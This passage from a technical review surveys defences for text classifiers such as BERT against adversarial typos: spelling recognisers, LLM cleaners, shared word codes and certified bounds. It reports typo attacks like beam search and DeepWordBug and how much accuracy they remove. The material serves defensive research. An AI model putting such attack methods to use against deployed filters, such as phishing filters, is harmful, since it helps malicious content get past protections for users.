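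"Beuatiful" has the same representation as "beautiful", so the swap doesn't change the network's input, and neither does any other reordering of the inner letters. A deletion removes one letter from the bag of inner letters, an insertion adds one, and a keyboard typo does both. The drawback is that "calm" and "clam" also have the same representation, and only the context can distinguish them.

A bidirectional recurrent network, which reads the sentence in both directions, then predicts the intended word at each position. It chooses from a vocabulary of 10,000 words or answers "unknown". To train it, Pruthi and colleagues made a random edit to each word in a set of film reviews and used the original words as the targets. They tried three ways of handling the words it doesn't recognise:

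- The pass-through variant leaves the word as it is, including any typo.
- The neutral variant replaces it with "a", a word about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background variant asks a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, which learned from 54,000 IMDB reviews.

They first measured the word error rate, the share of words that the front end gets wrong, on reviews with a random edit in every word that their attacks may change. The background variant had the lowest rate, 6.9%, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for neutral. About 5% of the words in the test reviews never occurred in the training reviews, and only the background model had a chance of restoring them. Using the background model alone raised the rate to 8.7%, because it had to choose among many more words.

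The neutral variant also damages correct text. Its word error rate on reviews with swapped letters was 8.7%, and since it can't distinguish these reviews from the originals, it must get the same 8.7% of words wrong when there are no typos. Many of these are probably rare words that it replaces with "a".

### Sensitivity

A low word error rate doesn't guarantee good protection, because an attacker needs only one misspelling that the front end gets wrong. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, the number of different classifier inputs that an attacker can produce through the front end, as a share of the edits tried. Let $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ be the edited versions of a sentence $s$. The recogniser $W$ corrects each one, and $V$ converts the result into the classifier's input, such as a list of tokens. Sensitivity is

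$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right],$$

where $\#_u$ counts the distinct inputs and $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over sentences. To estimate it, they chose one random word in each sentence and made every allowed edit to it.

For a classifier that reads subwords, the average sensitivity to insertions was 19.2% with pass-through, 1.3% with the background variant and 0.8% with the neutral one. At these rates, the 201 possible insertions into "beautiful" would give an attacker about 39, 3 and 2 different inputs. Percentages for different types of edit aren't comparable. "Beautiful" has only six possible swaps, so its sensitivity to swaps is at least one in six, or 17%, even if they all lead to the same input.

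The next table shows how BERT performed on SST-2 with each front end. After the Deadline, an open-source corrector that uses context, was the best free tool Pruthi and colleagues found in 2019. All figures are percentages, and the word error rates and sensitivities are for a mixture of edit types.

| Front end | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | After one chosen edit | After two chosen edits |
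|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | – | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Background | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Neutral | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Every front end helped far more than adversarial training, which reached 47.0% accuracy after one edit in the same study. But the recogniser with the fewest errors didn't provide the most protection. The background variant can turn different misspellings of a rare word into different wrong words, and the attacker can pick the most harmful one. The neutral variant loses the word, but it outputs "a" for every misspelling that the recogniser fails to recognise.

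The neutral variant outperforms the background variant by only two points for one edit and half a point for two. Results from the whole-word classifier are clearer evidence that sensitivity matters. This classifier maps all unfamiliar strings to UNK, so the pass-through and neutral variants have the same sensitivity, 11.3%, while the background variant has 13.1%. After one chosen edit, accuracy was 63.2% with the pass-through or neutral variant, 59.6% with the background variant, and 58.6% without any front end.

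The spelling corrector After the Deadline made the whole-word classifier more vulnerable, reducing its accuracy to 55.8% after one edit. This is probably because it sometimes replaced a misspelling with a wrong but meaningful word. Without the corrector, the classifier would have received UNK, which is less misleading.

Replacing unknown words with "a" does more harm when a task depends on names. Pruthi and colleagues also tested the front ends on 200 pairs of sentences from MRPC, the GLUE task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The neutral variant lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 89% to 84% because it changed correctly spelled names. Its accuracy under attack was 82.5% after either one or two edits. Pass-through kept clean accuracy at 89% and scored 84.5% after one edit and 81.5% after two, so it was probably the better choice for this task.

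### A typo in every word

These results depend on the attacker making only one or two edits. Jones and colleagues tested the neutral variant against an attacker who can make one edit in every word. They trained a separate recogniser on each of six GLUE tasks and used BERT as the classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Clean, BERT alone | Clean, with corrector | Attacked, BERT alone | Attacked, with corrector |
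|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.8 | 89.6 | 8.7 | 53.2 |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 87.7 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
| QQP (same question?) | 91.3 | 87.6 | 17.4 | 52.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.6 | 75.9 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 88.6 | 80.5 | 0.7 | 32.3 |
| RTE (does the sentence follow from the paragraph?) | 71.1 | 54.9 | 1.8 | 21.3 |
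| Average | 86.2 | 78.2 | 6.6 | 35.3 |

The corrector raised average accuracy under attack from 6.6% to 35.3%, but it lowered clean accuracy by eight points. On RTE, even clean accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On MRPC, an attacker who could edit every word reduced accuracy to 30.1%, whereas Pruthi and colleagues measured 82.5% with two edits. With a typo in every word, the attacker has many more chances to cause a wrong correction, and the recogniser has only misspelled words as context.

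True robust accuracy is probably even lower, because Jones and colleagues used the same limited beam search as before. Calculating it exactly would require running the corrector on every combination of typos, since a typo in one word can change the correction of another. Robust encodings, which give words and their typos fixed shared codes, avoid this problem by ignoring context.

Liu and colleagues also tested correctors on texts with many misspelled words, using five datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. In the first test, they used gradients to find the important words and gave each a random typo, up to 30 edits in total. In the second, they replaced every word they could with a real misspelling from a list of 38,373. The table shows what share of its clean accuracy each classifier lost on average.

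| System | Loss from typos in important words (%) | Loss from real misspellings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-word classifier, no corrector | 33.8 | 23.2 |
| With After the Deadline | 8.9 | 14.7 |
| With recogniser, 10,000 words | 14.6 | 13.8 |
| With recogniser, 78,000 words | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Classifier that reads characters, trained on typos | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The spell checker After the Deadline did better than either recogniser against typos in important words, unlike in most of the tests by Pruthi and colleagues. Liu's attacker didn't choose the specific typo, so a front end with high sensitivity was less of a disadvantage.

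Without a corrector, real misspellings did less harm than the attack, but they were harder for two of the three correctors to fix. Liu and colleagues attribute this to misspellings that are more than one or two edits from the intended word. The classifier that builds its word vectors from characters lost the least performance in both tests, and it needs no corrector. Its training used misspelled copies of the texts and rewarded it for giving a word and its typo similar vectors.

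### Newer correctors and the phishing filter

Language models are now much better at correcting spelling than dictionary tools. In *LMSpell*, Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025) trained several models on up to 5,000 sentences in each of nine languages. They scored corrections with a measure that penalises a wrong correction more than a missed error. On French, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 87 out of 100, while the conventional correctors JamSpell and ASpell scored 47 and 37. Even a 270-million-parameter Gemma model beat ASpell in every language where they could compare the two. They didn't test English, for which they consider spelling correction "more or less" solved. None of the tests involved an attacker, so the scores don't measure how many harmful typos would get through.

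Kulal and colleagues tested correction on phishing email filters. Their preprocessing step ran autocorrect with a maximum distance of two edits and split joined words such as "travelagency". They trained 15 classifiers with and without this step, then tested them on newer emails, 22,458 legitimate and 4,491 phishing. The F1 score, which combines the share of phishing emails caught with the share of flagged emails that are phishing, rose for nine classifiers and fell for six.

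The score of the classifier that had been best without correction fell from 86.6% to 84.4%. With correction, it caught about 4,180 phishing emails, up from 4,050, but it also flagged about 1,240 legitimate emails, up from 800. Fawcett's objection to judging spam filters by accuracy applies here, because flagging about 440 more legitimate emails is a serious harm to accept for catching 130 more phishing emails.

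The correction looked much more useful against attacks. DeepWordBug produced 412 emails that fooled this classifier, and when Kulal and colleagues ran them through the front end, the classifier caught 89% of them. After correction, it caught only 27 of the 51 emails (53%) that had fooled it under Pruthi's attack.

Both figures probably overstate the protection, because the attacks targeted the classifier without the corrector. An attacker with access to both could keep searching for typos that survive correction. Pruthi et al. and Jones et al. attacked the corrector and classifier together, so their results are a better guide to the worst case.

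### Language models that clean the text

A large language model can correct words in context and also undo other kinds of attack. Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, told a model to leave normal sentences unchanged and to edit suspicious ones as little as possible so that the classifier would label them correctly. Another language model wrote the attacks, which altered characters, words or whole sentences. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, these edits lowered the average attack success rate on six GLUE tasks by about 29 points, from roughly 42%.

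GPT-3.5 scored 97.7% on unaltered SST-2 reviews. On reviews cleaned after three kinds of character attack, it scored 96.1%, 75.8% and 89.1%. Lin and colleagues also set an attacking model and a cleaning model against each other for several rounds, and neither won outright. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger cleaner, DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through a text step by step and explains its changes. GPT-3.5 was again the classifier. Average attack success on three GLUE tasks fell from 37.3% to 24.2% for one version of the attack and from 42.9% to 24.3% for a stronger one. On full IMDB reviews, it fell from 38.7% to 30.1%. These attacks also mix edits to characters, words and sentences, so the results don't measure how well the method handles typos alone.

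Some of the cleaner's corrections are sensible, such as "girl" for "gurl". But in a mostly favourable film review that ended with "I hate the movie", it changed "hate" to "love" because the word seemed inconsistent with the rest. That restored the label in the test, but a real reviewer might have meant "hate". Such a cleaner infers sentiment as well as repairing spelling, so it can overwrite evidence that the classifier needs.

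Other defences rewrite text without looking for typos. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a method that hides some tokens and has a language model fill the gaps from context. The method improved accuracy under DeepWordBug and two word-substitution attacks. The risk is again that context doesn't determine the missing word, since "great" and "awful" both fit "the film was ___". A later method, DiffuseDef, works on the classifier's internal vectors instead. It adds random noise, removes it in several steps and combines the results.

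Language models often change text that was already correct, a problem known as over-correction. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) reduces it by keeping only the proposed edits that get enough votes. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) gives the model several sentences at once and tells it to make minimal edits. Both papers study grammar correction and do not test whether an attacker can exploit the remaining errors.

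The computation required is a further obstacle for filters that handle millions of messages. Guan and colleagues consider their method too slow for real-time use at high volume because the cleaner writes out its reasoning for every text. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), which converts informal spellings into standard ones, uses a smaller model to find the words that need changing and sends only the difficult ones to a large language model. This saves computation and avoids many unnecessary changes. In a filter under attack, however, any harmful typo the smaller model misses would reach the classifier uncorrected.

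## Mapping words and their typos to shared codes

Testing a context-based spelling corrector on every combination of typos takes too long. Jones and colleagues avoid this by treating each word separately. A fixed function maps every word and typo to a code, and the classifier takes the codes as input instead of the text. If "movie", "mvie" and "moovie" have the same code, the classifier receives the same input for all three, so its prediction can't differ between them.

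The codes depend only on word frequencies and on the edits the attacker may make, so developers can build them once and use them for any task. The classifier can have any design and needs only ordinary training on encoded texts.

### Testing every code sequence

Write $\pi(w)$ for the code of a single word $w$. The encoding of a text with the words $x_1,\dots,x_L$ is the sequence of their codes,

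$$\alpha(x)=\big(\pi(x_1),\dots,\pi(x_L)\big),$$

and the classifier $g$ predicts $g(\alpha(x))$. If $B(w)$ is the set of allowed versions of $w$, the attacker can give the word any code in

$$B_\pi(w)=\{\pi(\tilde w) : \tilde w\in B(w)\}.$$

The attacker edits each word independently, and $\pi$ encodes each word separately, so the number of code sequences the attacker can produce is the product of the number of codes they can produce for each word, $|B_\pi(x_1)|\times\dots\times|B_\pi(x_L)|$.

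Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions. Suppose typos can give "movie" two different codes and each of the other words only one. The classifier can then receive only two inputs, and running it on both shows whether any version causes an error. Doing this for every text in a test set gives the exact robust accuracy, which most other methods can only bound from above or below.

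Jones and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 code sequences per text and counted any text that exceeded it as an error. This affected only 0.009% of their test texts.

### Stability and fidelity

The codes need to be stable, meaning that typos rarely change a word's code, and to have fidelity, meaning that different words have different codes. These goals conflict. If every word has the same code, typos have no effect, but the classifier receives no information about the text except its length. The classifier can tell all words apart if every string has its own code, but then every typo changes its input.

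How much fidelity a classifier needs depends on the task. Jones and colleagues give the example that the numbers 2 and 6 can share a code if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if it is to find the remainder after division by 3. They wanted codes that work for many tasks, so they tried to give different words different codes, especially frequent words.

### Words that share a typo

Two words are hard to keep apart if the same typo can come from either. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the words "at", "abet", "about", "aunt" and "abrupt". In their example, the attacker can make one edit to each word but can't change its first or last letter.

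| Typo | Possible originals |
|---|---|
| aut | at, aunt |
| aet | at, abet |
| auet | aunt, abet |
| abot | abet, about |
| aboupt | about, abrupt |

These overlaps form a graph in which each word is a point and a line joins any two words that share a typo. "At", "aunt" and "abet" form a triangle. Lines also join "abet" to "about" and "about" to "abrupt".

The typo "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", but it can have only one code. If the two words have different codes, an attacker can use the typo to change the code of at least one of them. Jones and colleagues give each typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, which here is "at", so "aet" harms only texts that contain the rare word "abet".

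The vocabulary consists of the 100,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English that also appear in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. Strings outside the vocabulary, including correctly spelled rare words, get their codes in the same way as typos. If such a string is not one allowed edit away from any vocabulary word, it gets a special code for unknown strings.

Some typos are themselves vocabulary words, such as "bust" for "best". The edit has no effect if "best" and "bust" share a code, but then the classifier can't distinguish them in correctly spelled text either.

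### Connected components

The simpler construction gives the same code to all words linked by a chain of lines, a group called a connected component of the graph. All five words in the example belong to one component, so "at" and "about" share a code even though they have no typo in common.

This construction maximises stability, which Jones and colleagues define for a clustering $C$ of the vocabulary $w_1,\dots,w_N$ as

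$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|.$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the word's share of all word occurrences. Without the minus sign, the sum is the average number of codes an attacker can give a word, weighted by how often the word occurs. The best possible value is −1, and connected components reach it because every typo of a vocabulary word has the same code as the word.

With a large vocabulary, chains of shared typos can connect words that have little in common. For example, "host" and "heart" share no typo, but both share one with "heat". "Host" and "heat" can each become "hest", and deleting the "r" turns "heart" into "heat".

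### Agglomerative clusters

The other construction, agglomerative clustering, keeps more words apart but is a little less stable. It needs a measure of how much a shared code reduces accuracy. If "at" and "abet" share a code, nearly every training example with that code contains "at". The classifier will learn to treat the code as "at", so it will do worse on the few texts with "abet".

To express this in numbers, Jones and colleagues represent each word $w_i$ by a vector $\vec v_i$ with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Let $c(i)$ be the number of the cluster that contains $w_i$, and let $R_j$ be the total frequency of the words in cluster $j$. Each cluster gets the average of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency:

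$$\vec\mu_j=\frac{1}{R_j}\sum_{i\,:\,c(i)=j}\rho(w_i)\,\vec v_i.$$

Fidelity measures how far the words are from the averages of their clusters:

$$\mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert\vec v_i-\vec\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2.$$

The combined objective is

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C),$$

where the weight $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Fidelity and stability are both costs with a minus sign, so the aim is to maximise $\Phi$, although the paper describes this in places as minimising it.

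The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster. At each step, it merges the two linked clusters whose merger raises $\Phi$ the most, and it stops when no merger would raise $\Phi$. Clusters from different connected components never merge, so the code that Jones and colleagues published splits the computation into parallel jobs.

The effect on two single words is easy to calculate. Let their frequencies be $a$ and $b$. Their average is $\vec\mu=(a\vec v_a+b\vec v_b)/(a+b)$, and the squared distances from it are

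$$\lVert\vec v_a-\vec\mu\rVert^2=\frac{2b^2}{(a+b)^2},\qquad \lVert\vec v_b-\vec\mu\rVert^2=\frac{2a^2}{(a+b)^2}.$$

Both distances are zero before the merger, so the merger lowers fidelity by

$$a\cdot\frac{2b^2}{(a+b)^2}+b\cdot\frac{2a^2}{(a+b)^2}=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

If $b$ is the smaller frequency, this quantity is always less than $2b$. It is therefore small when a rare word is merged with a frequent one, and large when two frequent words are merged.

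The benefit depends on which word's typos the merger makes harmless. If it reduces the number of codes that typos can give the rarer word by one, stability rises by $b$. With $\gamma=0.3$, the value Jones and colleagues used, the weighted benefit is $0.7b$ and the weighted cost is less than $0.6b$, so the merger always raises $\Phi$. The same is true of any $\gamma$ up to one third.

However, the algorithm can keep two frequent words in separate clusters when only a rare word links them. Suppose that of 1,000 occurrences of the five example words, 600 are "at", 370 are "about", 20 are "aunt", 8 are "abrupt" and 2 are "abet". The algorithm first merges "at" with "aunt", then "about" with "abrupt", and then adds "abet" to the cluster with "at". The only typos that can still change a word's code are those that "abet" shares with "about", such as "abot". Merging the two remaining clusters would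 make these typos harmless too, but the weighted benefit would be only $0.7\times0.002=0.0014$. The weighted loss of fidelity would be about 0.133, so the algorithm stops.

| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separate | −1.034 | 0 | −0.724 |
| {at, aunt, abet} and {about, abrupt} | −1.002 | −0.058 | −0.719 |
| All five together | −1.000 | −0.503 | −0.851 |

Frequent words can still share a code if a typo turns one into the other. Swapping two letters turns "from" into "form", so giving them the same code makes both words more stable. If no other words were considered, the two would share a code at $\gamma=0.3$ however common they are.

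Jones and colleagues chose $\gamma=0.3$ because it gave the highest robust accuracy on held-out SST-2 reviews. With $\gamma=0$, the clusters are the connected components. As $\gamma$ increases, clean accuracy and the gap between clean and robust accuracy both grow, so robust accuracy rises at first and then falls.

### Results with BERT

Jones and colleagues use the most frequent word in each cluster as the cluster's code, because BERT has learned about ordinary words from its pretraining. With the clusters from the example, the encoded version of "my aunt lives in Leeds" would begin "my at lives". They replace unknown strings with the symbol that marks a hidden word in BERT's pretraining. They trained BERT on the encoded texts of six GLUE tasks, using the same clusters for all six. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the robust accuracies are exact.

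| Task | Plain BERT, clean | Connected components, clean | Connected components, robust | Agglomerative clusters, clean | Agglomerative clusters, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 65.7 | 61.4 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
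| RTE | 71.1 | 52.7 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 49.8 |
| Average | 86.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

Agglomerative clusters had an exact average robust accuracy of 71.3%. A limited beam search gave 6.6% for plain BERT and 35.3% for BERT with a spelling corrector, which are upper bounds on their true robust accuracies. The same search gave 73.4% for the agglomerative clusters, 2.1 points above the exact figure, because it missed some harmful typos.

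Agglomerative clusters lowered average clean accuracy by 10.1 points. The loss was largest on MNLI, where it fell from 84.6% to 69.1%, and smallest on MRPC, at 3.9 points. On RTE, robust accuracy was no better than guessing between the two answers, so the defence is of little use for that task.

Connected components had 3.4 points lower clean accuracy and 1.3 points lower robust accuracy. They merge more words, and the extra stability doesn't make up for the resulting loss in clean accuracy. The exception was QQP, where their robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

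Abad Rocamora and colleagues later trained their own BERT classifier on the agglomerative clusters. Its clean accuracy was 83.94%, and their Charmer attack made it misclassify only 0.96% of the texts it had classified correctly, as long as the attack followed rules like those used to build the clusters. The exact robust accuracies likewise cover only the edits for which Jones and colleagues built the codes.

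### How many code sequences a text has

An SST-2 review has $10^{97}$ variants on average under these rules, but with agglomerative clusters about two thirds of the reviews have only one code sequence. For those reviews, no allowed combination of typos changes the classifier's input. The next table gives the percentage of test texts with a single code sequence.

| Clusters | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
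|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 86.9 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 61.9 |
| Agglomerative | 65.6 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 25.2 | 45.9 |

Even connected components don't reach 100%, because the texts contain words outside the vocabulary. A rare surname may get the code for unknown strings, while one of its typos is close enough to a vocabulary word to get that word's code.

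These counts also help explain why an attacker who edits four words can do as much damage as one who edits every word. An edit can help the attacker only if the word has more than one possible code. On SST-2 and RTE, most texts have fewer than nine code sequences. Four words with two possible codes each would give 16 sequences, so these texts contain at most three words worth editing.

### Scrambled inner letters

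Single-edit typos produce large clusters because they link words in chains such as "at", "abet", "about". Scrambling the inner letters doesn't create such chains. Two words can share a scrambled form only if they have the same first letter, last letter and letters in between, as "calm" and "clam" do, so any third word that shares a scrambled form with "calm" also shares it with "clam".

Jones and colleagues built connected components for an attacker who may put the inner letters of every word in any order. A word's code is determined by its first letter, its sorted inner letters and its last letter. Scrambling changes none of these, even in words outside the vocabulary, so every scrambled version of a text has the same code sequence. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy, at 81.4% on average. A beam-search attack that scrambled words reduced plain BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%.

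The codes lower clean accuracy by 4.8 points on average, less than half the drop from the agglomerative clusters for single-edit typos. The drop is zero on MRPC, 0.6 points on SST-2, 8.4 on MNLI and 9.7 on RTE.

Merging words probably explains little of this loss, because few English words differ only in the order of their inner letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found only 1,372 such words among about 1.09 million distinct word forms in the British National Corpus. A more likely cause is that Jones and colleagues give all words outside their vocabulary the same code, which removes many names.

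Some of the 1,372 words are very common, including "from", "form", "could" and "cloud". Sperduti and Moreo tested whether context is enough to tell them apart. They hid the ambiguous word in 2.55 million sentences, with the other words spelled normally, and checked which candidate BERT rated most likely. BERT was right 96.58% of the time overall, including 99.7% of the sentences with "form" but only 39.1% of those with "spectre", for which the alternative was "sceptre".

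A classifier can therefore recover much of the information the codes lose if it learns to use context. Sperduti and Moreo also trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on normal text and one on text with each word's inner letters sorted. After 500,000 training steps, their average scores on eight GLUE tasks were 0.712 for normal text and 0.675 for sorted text. Another 1.5 million steps raised the second model's score to 0.709. The first model didn't get the same extra training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gap would close if both models trained for the same number of steps.

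The order of the inner letters seems to matter more for grammar. At judging whether sentences are grammatical, the model for sorted text scored 0.138 after the extra training, compared with 0.195 for the model for normal text.

### What shared codes lose

The clusters for single-edit typos merge many more real words. Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, give the example of a sentence about the quiz show host Alex Trebek recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. The agglomerative clusters replace "host" with "heart", "minor" with "mother", "Los" with "less" and "Trebek" with "think". The sentence contained no typos, so the clusters damage ordinary users' text as well as attackers'.

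Nguyen and Chen estimated that, on GLUE texts with varying numbers of typos, 67.8% of the words in the encoded text matched the original words, compared with 86.3% for a recogniser like that of Pruthi and colleagues. This measure exaggerates how much information a classifier trained on the codes loses. If "minor" always becomes "mother", the classifier can learn what the code usually means in its task. It loses information only when the text could also have contained another word with the same code.

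The codes hurt performance most on tasks that depend on names. Nguyen and Chen found that the codes did worse than their own method, FiRo, at identifying the names of people, places and organisations in news text, even when the text had no typos.

The codes ignore context, so "aut" has the same code in "my aut lives in Leeds" and "look aut the map". Jones and colleagues see no basic conflict between context and robust encodings, but they consider it an open technical problem to make stable codes that use context. If each word's code depended on the whole sentence, one typo could change many codes, and the number of possible code sequences would no longer be a simple product of the number of possible codes for each word.

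Robust accuracy also leaves out part of the loss. If "best" and "bust" share a code, a classifier gives the same answer to "the best film" and "the bust film". Robust accuracy counts this as a success because it is defined as if an allowed edit never changes the right answer. The harm appears only in clean accuracy on texts where "bust" is the intended word.

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) uses shared codes to defend against attackers who replace whole words. It gives close synonyms the same code, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. This should do less harm than giving "host" and "heart" the same code, because synonyms have similar meanings.

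### Later methods that keep more clean accuracy

Several later methods, the main ones from 2022 and 2023, lose less accuracy on clean text, but their tests don't measure robust accuracy exactly. Sperduti and Moreo observe in their survey that few new methods against misspellings have appeared since large language models arrived, probably because experiments with such models are expensive.

FiRo uses clusters but chooses among the words in them. For each word in the text, it collects all vocabulary words within one edit, always fewer than 100, and picks the one that best fits the word's letters and its two immediate neighbours. "Aut" can therefore become "aunt" in one sentence and "at" in another. Using only the immediate neighbours as context also limits how far a typo's effect can spread.

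Nguyen and Chen compared FiRo with agglomerative clusters on the same six GLUE tasks. FiRo had higher accuracy on clean text. When the attacker could query the whole system and BERT had been trained on FiRo's output, FiRo also did better with up to three edited words. The agglomerative clusters did better with four to seven, the most they tested. The accuracies under attack come from a beam search, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

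*MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) replaces BERT's tokenizer and token vectors with a neural network that reads characters. The network learns from misspelled sentences to produce the vectors BERT would have received for the correct spelling. Developers can add it to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier. It can also give an ambiguous typo a vector between those of two words, whereas mapping words to shared codes requires choosing one code for the typo.

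They tested 500 texts from each dataset with an attack that misspells up to ten words, chosen for their association with the predicted class, and tries at most four edits per word. SST-5 contains film reviews with five grades instead of two, and Yelp-2 contains positive and negative reviews of businesses. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Plain BERT | Agglomerative clusters | MockingBERT |
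|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.0 → 60.6 | 78.6 → 72.0 | 86.8 → 70.6 |
| Yelp-2 | 95.2 → 71.2 | 90.4 → 86.4 | 95.2 → 88.6 |
| SST-2 | 91.4 → 42.2 | 75.8 → 72.6 | 86.2 → 57.0 |
| SST-5 | 56.2 → 5.8 | 41.0 → 34.6 | 51.6 → 10.8 |

MockingBERT kept more clean accuracy than the clusters on every dataset. On the longer IMDB and Yelp reviews, it was about as accurate as the clusters under attack. The clusters were much more robust on the single sentences of SST-2 and SST-5, where ten typos can affect most of the important words. Jezabek and Singh may understate the clusters' clean accuracy, since they measured 75.8% on SST-2, while Jones and colleagues reported 83.1%.

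Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, trained a small network to turn each word into a list of 256 numbers, with similar numbers for a word and its typos. A classifier can therefore treat "beuatiful" much like "beautiful", and because RETVec doesn't merge words, the classifier can still distinguish words that are one edit apart. Google put RETVec in Gmail's spam filter.

In tests by Bursztein and colleagues, RETVec did not reduce accuracy on clean text. Averaged over four datasets and three classifier designs, accuracy was 88.0% with RETVec, 87.1% with whole words and 85.8% with a common subword tokenizer. They trained all these classifiers from scratch, so the results don't show how RETVec would work with a pretrained model like BERT. With typos in 20% of the words, classifiers with RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than the others. But RETVec still turns different typos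 into slightly different numbers, so testing every input an attacker could try is as impractical as it is for plain BERT.

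## Proofs that no allowed edit changes the prediction

A mathematical proof can sometimes cover all of a classifier's possible inputs at once when there are too many to test one by one. Researchers turned to proofs partly because defences that resist known attacks often fail against new ones. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, recall that a leading machine learning conference accepted nine papers on defences in 2018, and that stronger attacks had defeated six of the defences months before the conference began.

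A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same throughout the uncertainty set. It doesn't show that the prediction is right. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, if a classifier is confidently wrong about a review, a certificate only guarantees that it will stay wrong after any allowed edit.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation sends ranges of values through a network instead of single values. Suppose one unit computes $2a-b$, and the allowed edits can move $a$ anywhere between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 0.5 and 1. The lowest possible result is $2\times0-1=-1$, and the highest is $2\times1-0.5=1.5$. Many networks then turn negative values into zero, which leaves a range from 0 to 1.5.

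For a whole layer that computes $Wx+b$ from inputs between $l$ and $u$, the limits are

$$\text{lower}=W^+l+W^-u+b,\qquad \text{upper}=W^+u+W^-l+b,$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for the score of each class. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed edit can change the prediction.

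The ranges are often wider than necessary because they ignore how values depend on one another. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal and both range from 0 to 1, $a-b$ is always 0, but the method gives it a range from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up from layer to layer.

For text, the first difficulty is choosing the starting ranges. A character-level network reads one vector per character, and the attacker may edit any position, so the ranges at each position have to cover every character that could appear there. Together the ranges form a box, which also contains texts in which every character has changed at once. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that if the attacker may use any character, the box contains every text of the same length. A box around "a fine film" then includes "a dull film", so no useful proof is possible.

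Huang and colleagues avoid this by starting from a tighter shape called a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to any number of dimensions. Suppose a two-letter text is the point (0, 0), replacing its first letter moves it to (1, 0), and replacing its second moves it to (0, 1). The smallest box around these points is a square, which also contains (1, 1), the text with both letters replaced. The triangle whose corners are the original three points excludes (1, 1).

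For a budget of $\delta$ replacements, they stretch the simplex away from the original text by a factor of $\delta$. If $x$ is the vector of the original text and $p^{(m)}$ is the vector of the text with the $m$-th possible replacement, the new corners are $x$ itself and

$$z^{(m)}=x+\delta\,\big(p^{(m)}-x\big).$$

With $\delta=2$, the triangle has corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and (1, 1) lies halfway between the last two. This works for any budget because replacements at different positions add up. A text with $\delta$ replacements is the average of the $\delta$ corresponding corners, so it lies inside the stretched simplex.

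The number of corners doesn't grow with the number of edits allowed. In the AG-News test data, the largest set of keyboard typos has 722 texts for one edit and 260,282 for two, but the simplex has 722 corners in both cases. The method runs each corner through the first layer and records the lowest and highest value of every unit. Checking the corners is enough because a weighted sum over a simplex always reaches its extremes at a corner. From the second layer on, the method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each unit, which takes two passes through the rest of the network, one for each limit.

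After ordinary training, the ranges are so wide that the method can certify very few texts. Huang and colleagues therefore train the network with a mixed loss,

$$L=\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\delta),y).$$

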